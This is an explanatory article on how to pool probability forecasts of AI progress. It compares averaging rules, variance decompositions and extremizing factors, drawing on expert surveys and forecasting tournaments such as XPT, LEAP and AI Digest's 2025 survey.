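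Averaging log-odds at each date fails for a different reason. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't distinguish them from certainty, and many respondents also gave exactly 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the probabilities at less extreme limits, but the choice of limits largely determined the answer. Limits of about 10% and 90% made the result resemble the ordinary average of probabilities, but they are hard to defend because the survey asked half its respondents for the dates by which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

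That left the mean and the median of the probabilities. The median is lower than the mean for early dates, when a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up, and higher for late dates, when a minority with very low probabilities holds the mean down. If a fifth of respondents give almost no chance before 2100, the mean can't rise much above 80% by then, but the median can reach 99%. The published curve for high-level machine intelligence accordingly takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 63 to reach 80%, in 2110.

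Adamczewski preferred the median, but only because it gives the same answer whether one pools dates or probabilities, and he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The mean has a clearer justification if the respondents hold rival views of AI progress, since it keeps the minority's probability in the result. Keeping that probability matters for planning because early dates leave the least time to prepare.

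### Curves through three points

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Grace and colleagues minimized the squared differences in probability, so a gap between 90% and 99.98% counted as a small error. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which made the odds 777 times as high. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents.

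Adamczewski replaced the poorly fitting gamma distributions with flexible curves that matched every point exactly, and the pooled average moved very little. In a linear pool, changing one person's 90% to 99.98% raises the average by at most ten percentage points divided by the number of respondents. In a pool of log-odds, the same error moves that person's log-odds by ln 777, or 6.7, which is more than the distance from 50% to 99.8%. An organization that wants to use log-odds therefore has to ask about the tails directly instead of relying on a fitted curve.

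The same caution applies to newer surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that when LEAP asks for a quantity, such as a share of working hours, panelists usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The analysts fit a curve to each panelist's answers and average the curves. Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles, so the tails depend largely on which type of curve the analysts choose.

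### Forecasts that include "never"

If a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%. Suppose C gives a 40% chance that it never arrives but agrees with B about when it will arrive if it does. Averaging the probabilities of A and C gives 55% by 2040 and 20% for "never". Quantile averaging works only below 60%, where C's curve levels off. C's 50% date is 2060, which averages with A's to 2045, but C has no 70% date to average. The log pool gives "never" 0% because A does.

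Some surveys ask separately whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with LEAP's panelists. This keeps "never" separate from very late dates, but we have to recombine each person's answers before pooling. If we instead pool the two parts separately for A and C, the average chance of arrival is 80%, and the average chance of arrival by 2040, assuming AGI does arrive, is 58%. Multiplying these gives 46%, which is too low, since the correct average is 55%. The error comes from weighting A's and C's dates equally, when A's deserve more weight because A gave arrival a higher probability.

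When a survey has no separate question about "never", respondents who doubt that advanced AI will ever arrive can only express that doubt by giving very late dates. Some respondents who gave enormous numbers in the AI Impacts data may have meant "probably never" rather than a literal forecast. Averaging probabilities limits the distortion, because answers of a thousand years and a million years both add almost nothing to the probability for 2050.

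### Dates or probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to give either probabilities for set dates or dates for set probabilities, so the two groups should have held similar views. Yet the median respondent asked for dates gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median answer among those asked for probabilities was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

Averaging the two groups' curves gives a compromise between question formats rather than between people who disagree, since the same person might have given either answer. Adamczewski notes that a purist could describe expert opinion on the question as undefined or unstable. A survey could reduce the problem by asking each person in both formats, showing them where their answers conflict, and letting them revise those answers before pooling.

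The larger gap between questions about tasks and occupations raises the same problem. Adamczewski treated these as two versions of one question and weighted them equally. With median pooling, the combined forecast reached 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He was moderately confident that combining them was an improvement, partly because readers were choosing between them anyway. Six of the seven articles he found that cited either date gave only the earlier one, for tasks. But the combination is defensible only if respondents understood the two questions as describing the same event.

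### Uncertainty within and between forecasters

A pooled distribution can be wide because each forecaster is unsure or because they disagree. The law of total variance separates these causes:

total variance = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means.

This is the same formula as Cooke's for the linear pool. For A and B, it gives a total variance of 152, of which 52 (34%) is uncertainty within forecasters and 100 (66%) is disagreement between them.

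For every question on which panelists had given a range, LEAP's analysts split the variance of the pooled distribution into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. On average, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%, but the split varied by question. For the proportion of American working hours that generative AI will assist, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The analysts warn that the pooled distribution is meant to show the full range of opinion and is not necessarily the most accurate forecast.

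Variance is a poor measure for arrival dates, because a small chance of arrival in the year 3000 can outweigh everything else, and "never" has no date at all. A more stable method is to choose a deadline and split the variance of the yes/no outcome. If the forecasters give probabilities pᵢ with an average of P, then

P(1 − P) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

For A and B in 2040, this is 0.244 = 0.067 + 0.177, so disagreement accounts for 73% of the uncertainty about that deadline. The formula works with any forecast, including one that gives a 40% chance that advanced AI never arrives.

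In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) divided the variance further to find out what people disagree about. They asked economists, AI experts and others for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic forecasts both overall and under each scenario. In an invented example from their appendix, two forecasters give rapid progress probabilities of 40% and 10%, but both expect economic growth of 6% to 8% if progress is rapid and about 2% if it isn't. In that case, 89% of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will occur.

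The scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the variance in economists' and AI experts' combined forecasts of economic growth in 2050. Another 69% was each person's own uncertainty within a scenario, and 26% was disagreement about growth within the same scenario. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounted for less than 1%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come. This conclusion assumes that respondents understood the scenarios in similar ways. It also implies that a better pooled date for advanced AI would do little to narrow a pooled forecast of growth.

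The balance can also vary between groups. In forecasts of the share of American adults in the labor force in 2050, disagreement between people made up 62% of the variance among AI experts and 26% among superforecasters. The choice of pooling rule matters more for the AI experts, because all the rules in the table above give the same result when everyone submits the same curve.

### What a median of medians leaves out

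Many reports summarize a survey by taking the median of respondents' median dates. In one hypothetical group, three forecasters each have a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 3 years. In another, three forecasters have means of 2030, 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The median of medians is 2040 for both groups, but the average probability of arrival by 2032 is 0.4% in the first and 26% in the second. A government preparing for early arrival would treat these as very different forecasts.

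Adding a range helps only if readers know what it measures. In LEAP's question about working hours in 2030, the median of the panelists' medians was 18%. The middle half of those medians ran from 9% to 30%, which reflects only disagreement between panelists. The median panelist's own 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, which reflect only individual uncertainty. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which includes both, ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

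Grace and colleagues plotted a 95% confidence interval around their average curve. The interval is narrow because they surveyed many people. It shows how precisely they estimated the average, not how closely the respondents agreed. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. With answers about tasks and occupations combined, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

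The share of people who expect advanced AI by a certain date is also easy to mistake for the probability that it will arrive by then. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 90% of the respondents to one survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. If "expected" refers to each person's median date, those respondents gave it at least a 50% chance by 2040, and the rest gave it at most 50%. The respondents' average probability could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

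## What AI forecasting tournaments and panels have measured

Only questions with known answers can show how accurate pooled forecasts about AI have been. One of the largest sets of such questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The tournament's 172 questions had deadlines from 2024 to the end of the century. Participants gave initial forecasts, spent four months discussing them, and could then revise. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), participants earned bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and correctly predicting what others would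 forecast. The institute wanted to find out whether these skills are early signs of reliability, because the longest-range forecasts can't be scored until 2100.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views during four months of discussion. If the participants had disagreed only because they knew different things, the discussion should have brought them closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Some participants later described simpler problems: their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, the written notes were hasty, and replies could take more than a week.

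These explanations have different implications for pooling. If the forecasters had shared their evidence and still disagreed, multiplying their odds would count the same evidence repeatedly. If the discussion was poor, some may still have known things the others did not.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

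Pooling forecasts affected accuracy more than the choice between experts and superforecasters did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecast. If individual scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of that size would move a forecaster from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile.

The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm, but not trend extrapolation. The questions favored the algorithms because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result does not show that trend extrapolation would do as well on questions about sudden advances in AI.

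These comparisons show the benefit of pooling, but they don't show whether a linear or log pool of the same forecasts would have done better than the median.

### The questions about AI

Four of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which AI systems did in July 2025. The two groups gave these probabilities to the outcomes that occurred:

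| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures seem to be the probabilities each group assigned to a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because results would fall in the upper and lower halves of their distributions equally often. Both groups' figures were well below 50%, and the superforecasters' were lower on every question. This is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four results.

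The participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both. They may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI partly because they expected faster technological progress in general, which also made them less accurate on climate technology.

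Earlier forecasts had also underestimated AI. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to forecast AI scores on MATH and other tests. Hypermind predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH in mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with those of Hypermind and Metaculus, another forecasting platform. Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were close to the results on both MATH and MMLU, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

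Steinhardt ranked Metaculus above the XPT's experts, and those experts above the XPT's superforecasters. This part of the ranking is less reliable because the XPT had asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts against Metaculus's latest prediction for 2024. That standard favored Metaculus. The later XPT results support placing the experts above the superforecasters on these tests. But the ranking compares groups that answered at different times through different interfaces, so it doesn't test pooling rules.

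The superforecasters' first answers about MATH also show how a whole group can miss the same news. In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. The XPT's initial stage took place around then, but the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva's result, and that some experts may have done better just because they heard of it in time. Telling the participants about the result could have supplied the missing information, which no method of averaging their first answers could do.

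### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging works by canceling errors in opposite directions. Suppose each forecast of a benchmark score contains an error b that everyone shares and a separate individual error with variance σ². If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

b² + σ²/n.

Adding people shrinks only the second term. If b and σ are both 10 percentage points, the typical error is 14.1 points for one forecaster, 10.2 for an average of 25, and just over 10 for an average of a thousand.

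For yes/no questions, there is a similar formula for the Brier score:

score of the linear pool = average individual score − variance of the forecasts.

The linear pool therefore improves on its members' average score only to the extent that they disagree. On the Olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% score 0.955 and 0.835, an average of 0.895. Their linear pool is about 5.5% and scores 0.894. Averaging gained almost nothing because the two groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome.

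The other rules do worse in this case. The log pool of 2.3% and 8.6% is 4.5%, and the multiplicative pool is 0.2%. Extremizing away from 50% would also have moved the forecast further from the outcome. A rule that stays within the range of the individual forecasts can never be more accurate than the highest forecast when an event happens, or the lowest when it doesn't.

On any single yes/no question, some forecaster always does at least as well as the average. Over many questions, the average usually does best because the best forecaster changes from question to question. But on all four AI tests, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters and were more accurate, so averaging in the superforecasters' forecasts would have made the experts' less accurate each time.

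If we knew in advance that forecasters would underestimate AI progress, we could correct for it by raising every forecast, but the error may have shrunk or reversed by the time we apply the correction. Large groups' forecasts are also unbiased on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A platform's good overall calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that its AI forecasts are calibrated.

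### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The XPT's organizers hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to believe. They divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's median estimates of risks by 2100. They also found that the correlations between accuracy and each kind of risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible, which also limits its use for weighting forecasters.

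Despite this result, more skilled forecasters may still tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which weakens any correlation between scores and risk estimates. For example, if the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.4, but skill explained only a tenth of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. That is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 169 people.

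The short-run questions may also have been poorly suited to separating the two sides. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the finding that the people most and least concerned about AI risk had "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides give similar forecasts for 2024, they will get similar scores, whichever side is right about 2100.

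The sample was also unusual, so a different group of experts might have shown a different pattern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Under log loss, a "yes" would give superforecasters a penalty of 4.6 and experts 2.4, while a "no" would leave the two groups' scores close together.

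### AI Digest's survey of 2025

A newer test used a very different group. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress by the end of the year, and 421 responded. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. Epoch AI describes them as mostly early in their careers and expecting advanced AI soon. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

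The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the pooled forecast was the median of each person's median prediction. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column below shows how many of those ranges contained the answer.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
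|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
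| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of the XPT's participants. They were too low for Cybench and OSWorld, slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, and almost exact for the other two. Raising them all to correct for the XPT's error would have made some of them less accurate.

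The result for FrontierMath was partly luck. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of earlier forecasts was about 30% below the final result, and the median of later ones was about 10% above it. The pooled forecast was 40%, because the errors of people who had not seen the news partly offset the errors of people who overreacted to it.

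Revenue is a clearer case of shared error. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure for OpenAI, which dated from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times its starting level.

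Overall, about 77% of individuals' ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The figure varied from 58% to 87% across questions, so individuals were not simply overconfident about everything. On revenue it was 58%, or 22 percentage points too low. If the 111 people had each had an independent 80% chance of being right, chance would typically have moved the figure by only about 4 points. The shortfall was larger because many of them missed in the same direction.

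A linear pool would have preserved some of the forecasters' uncertainty. If each range left equal chances above and below it, everyone whose range contained $30.4 billion gave at least a 10% chance to revenue that high or higher. Since 58% of the ranges contained it, a linear pool of all the forecasters' distributions would have given that outcome at least a 5.8% chance. The median of medians, $16 billion, doesn't show how likely a much higher figure was. The published results do not compare pooling rules, so we don't know which one would have scored best.

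The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Three of these questions resolved, all "yes". The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The last median was below 50% because respondents doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

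As in the XPT, accuracy did not show whose long-run view was right. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Their similar accuracy weakens the inference that AI is on track for 2030, which the AI Futures Project notes would "naively" follow from good benchmark forecasts by a group with that median date. Two forecasters can expect the same test scores and disagree about how much progress those scores indicate towards machines that can do every job.

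### LEAP's panel and its summaries

LEAP surveys the same people every month, whereas tournaments and yearly surveys measure forecasts only occasionally. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The experts' professions make little difference to the pooled forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Changing the balance between economists and computer scientists would therefore have little effect on the pooled forecast, even though individual experts disagree widely.

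For most questions, LEAP publishes the median of the experts' own median forecasts. For questions that divide the future into categories, the analysts use the linear pool instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that this keeps the probabilities summing to 100%, whereas taking a separate median for each category might not. LEAP's analysts chose these rules to summarize opinion and have not yet compared their accuracy with that of other rules.

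### A correction about what the panel had predicted

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% of the panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The white paper, published in November 2025, originally reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers pointed out the difference within weeks, and the institute corrected the wording.

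Forecasters can predict the same share of votes but hold very different beliefs. Suppose one is sure that exactly 23% of the panelists will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that they all will and a 77% chance that none will. Both answer 23%, but the first gives no chance to a majority choosing "rapid", while the second gives it a 23% chance. No pooling rule could recover this difference from their answers alone.

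If panelists reported the share they expected on average, the 23% average estimates the chance that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid". It is not the probability that everything in the scenario will happen, because panelists had to pick the closest of three descriptions. Pooling it with another forecaster's probability of rapid progress would combine answers to different questions.

The same white paper reports that 23% of experts expect AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, meaning that their median forecasts are at least that high. The 23% is a share of experts, so it isn't a probability of the outcome either. LEAP later asked whether most panelists would agree that AGI exists. That is a yes/no event, so the rules for pooling probabilities apply.

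### How LEAP's forecasts have moved and fared

In spring 2026, the institute repeated one of its first questions, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

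This change looks larger in some summaries than in others. The average increase was only 0.20, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. But the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. That rise exaggerates how much people changed their minds, because a small shift in probability can change which outcome a person ranks first.

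Superforecasters are also no longer consistently more cautious than experts. In the same survey, their median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The institute did not ask these questions in the first survey, so the answers do not show how far anyone's dates moved.

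Early outcomes suggest that LEAP's experts underestimated some near-term progress. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of the set's 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, which makes the advance look smaller. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored more than twice what the experts had forecast for 2026.

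Experts in the spring survey also forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The evaluation group METR had measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, which was already most of the increase the median expert had forecast by the end of the year.

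LEAP's experts also gave a median of 60% to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. AI solved one in 2026, as Alexander recounts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, so the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for one of 30%. The median was on the right side of 50%, but it hid a wide disagreement in which the experts who gave higher probabilities were more accurate.

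An event can seem to settle a forecasting question without meeting its terms. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not resolve the question as "yes", because the models were already public and the question covered only restrictions on initial release.

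## Extremizing the pooled forecast

When several people have separate reasons for thinking an event likely, the average of their forecasts is usually too cautious. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from a baseline. If L is the pooled log-odds, b the log-odds of the baseline and d the extremizing factor, then

extremized log-odds = b + d × (L − b).

Most people who extremize use a baseline of 50%, which has log-odds of zero, so the formula just multiplies the pooled log-odds by d, which raises the odds to the power d. For example, a pooled forecast of 80% has odds of 4, and d = 1.5 changes these to 4^1.5 = 8, or 89%.

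| Pooled forecast | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.73 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 67% | 73% |
| 80% | 89% | 92% | 97% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

A factor of 1 leaves the log pool unchanged. With n forecasters, a factor of n gives the multiplicative pool, or its prior-corrected version if the baseline is the forecasters' shared prior. Factors between 1 and n give forecasts between those of the two rules. When Tammet and colleagues simulated two forecasters with partly shared evidence, the best adjustment they found was equivalent to a factor of 1.2.

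With three or more outcomes, one should raise each probability to the power d and rescale the results to sum to one. Extremizing each outcome separately away from 50% would change the probabilities of three equally likely outcomes from one third to 26% each, for a total of 78%.

### Why pooled forecasts are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the problem to random error and missing evidence. Random error matters because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two people misjudge it by equal amounts of log-odds in opposite directions, so that one reports 81% and the other 98.8%. Their average is 90%, because the error towards 50% is larger in percentage points. The log pool is 95%. Random error doesn't distort the median in this way either.

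Missing evidence affects the linear pool, the log pool and the median alike. Each forecaster knows they have seen only part of the evidence and stays closer to 50% to allow for the rest. This is sensible for one person, but the group has seen more than any one member. Baron and colleagues suggest comparing the mean with the median to separate the two causes, since only missing evidence affects the median.

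People also tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of very likely ones. Averaging doesn't remove this bias, because most people share it.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts

An average of forecasts can be underconfident even when the individual forecasts have no random error or bias. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites proofs by Hora (2004) and by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) that the linear pool is underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting showed that an average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated unless the forecasters always agree.

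Suppose half of all the events in question happen, and two forecasters each receive an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Each reports 80% after a favorable signal and 20% after an unfavorable one, so both are perfectly calibrated. Over 100 questions, we would expect the following:

| Reports | Linear pool | Questions | Events that happen | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 80% | 34 | 32 | 94% |
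| One 80%, one 20% | 50% | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Both 20% | 20% | 34 | 2 | 6% |

When the linear pool gives 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. The log pool gives the same three forecasts here, so it is miscalibrated too.

The general argument for the linear pool uses variance and covariance, which measures how closely two quantities move together. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The covariance of the average forecast with the outcome is therefore the average of the forecasters' variances. But averaging cancels some of the variation, so the variance of the average is lower than this whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree. The ratio

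average of the forecasters' variances / variance of the average forecast

is then greater than one. It is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the pool, so on average, each percentage point by which the pool differs from the base rate corresponds to more than one percentage point in how often the event happens. In the example, the ratio is 0.09/0.0612 = 1.47. Moving the pool 1.47 times as far from 50% turns 80% into 94%, the correct figure.

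The result depends on the individual forecasts being calibrated. If the two forecasters in the example exaggerated their evidence and reported 94% and 6% instead of 80% and 20%, their average would be perfectly calibrated, and extremizing would make it worse. So before extremizing, one has to know whether the forecasters are overconfident. If they are, averaging may already have corrected for their overconfidence, as it seems to have done in most of Cooke's studies.

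### Estimating the factor from past questions

The most direct way to choose d is to find the value that would have worked best on questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues did this with the geopolitical forecasts described earlier, which covered 69 events. In their model, each person's log-odds are the correct log-odds shrunk toward zero, plus random error. A single parameter measures the shrinkage, and the pool multiplies the average log-odds by that parameter. They argue that having only one parameter makes the method robust against overfitting, or fitting accidents of the data too closely.

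Good values of the factor ranged from about 1.16, which moves a pooled forecast of 80% to 83%, to 3.92, which moves it to 99.6%. The post *Aggregating forecasts* points out that the model's assumptions about how forecasts are distributed did not hold in the real data. The improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on those assumptions, but their failure makes it harder to tell whether the same factor would suit another group.

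A factor chosen after the outcomes are known will also nearly always seem to help, because unless the pool was already perfectly calibrated, some value of d other than 1 would have improved its past scores. The factor is useful only if it also improves the forecasts on later questions.

### A factor that guards against the worst case

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a factor without any past data. They imagine choosing a pooling rule first, after which an adversary chooses what each expert knows so as to make the rule perform badly. For k experts, the factor is

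d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five, 1.62 for ten and 1.71 for fifty. It approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

A pooling rule can be measured by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with reporting the prior, as a share of the reduction possible with all the experts' evidence. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing the average guarantees 76%. No other rule can guarantee more than 76% for two experts, even if it uses the prior. With five experts, the guarantees fall to 20%, 34% and 41%, respectively.

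The factor stays far below k because it is a compromise. The best factor can be as high as k if the experts' evidence is independent, and is 1 if they all have the same evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if these were the only two possibilities, the best fixed factor would be 2k/(k + 1), or close to 2 for a large group. Their own factor is lower because it also allows for other ways evidence might overlap.

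The guarantee requires the experts to share a prior, update on their evidence correctly and report what they believe. The person pooling the forecasts must know the prior. The experts' evidence must also satisfy a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that a piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has the others. More precisely, if two groups of experts both learn one more expert's evidence, the first group must not find it harder to predict what the second believes.

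That condition can fail. One expert might know how much computing power a planned AI model needs, and another might know how much the company has. Either fact alone might barely change a forecast, but together they could settle whether the company will train the model this year. If both experts report the prior, their average is also the prior, and no extremizing factor can move it.

The theorem is about forecasts of quantities, and it multiplies the distance between the average and the prior on the original scale. With a prior of 10% and an average forecast of 70%, a factor of 1.73 would give 114%. People avoid impossible probabilities by applying the factor to log-odds instead, but the proof doesn't cover that version. Neyman himself thinks the factor should ideally come from data.

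### How much evidence the forecasters share

Using a fixed factor means ignoring what we may know about a particular group. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show why this matters with an example. Someone draws a coin from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. If both see the same flip come up heads, each says 2/3, which is also the right pooled answer. If they see separate flips and both come up heads, each still says 2/3, but the right pooled answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the right factor is 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

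Neyman and Roughgarden give a third case with the same reports. A coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and two people each see a separate flip come up heads. Each would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, but their pooled forecast should be 3/4, which corresponds to an extremizing factor of 1.58. The two people's evidence is as separate as in the basket example with two flips, but here even a long run of heads could come from a coin that sometimes lands tails.

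For larger groups, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar treat the evidence as a large number of small items, each counting for or against the event, and the event happens if the total is positive. Suppose each of n forecasters sees a share δ of all the evidence, and any two of them have a share λ of their own evidence in common. With a prior of 50%, the right factor is

γ × √((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ).

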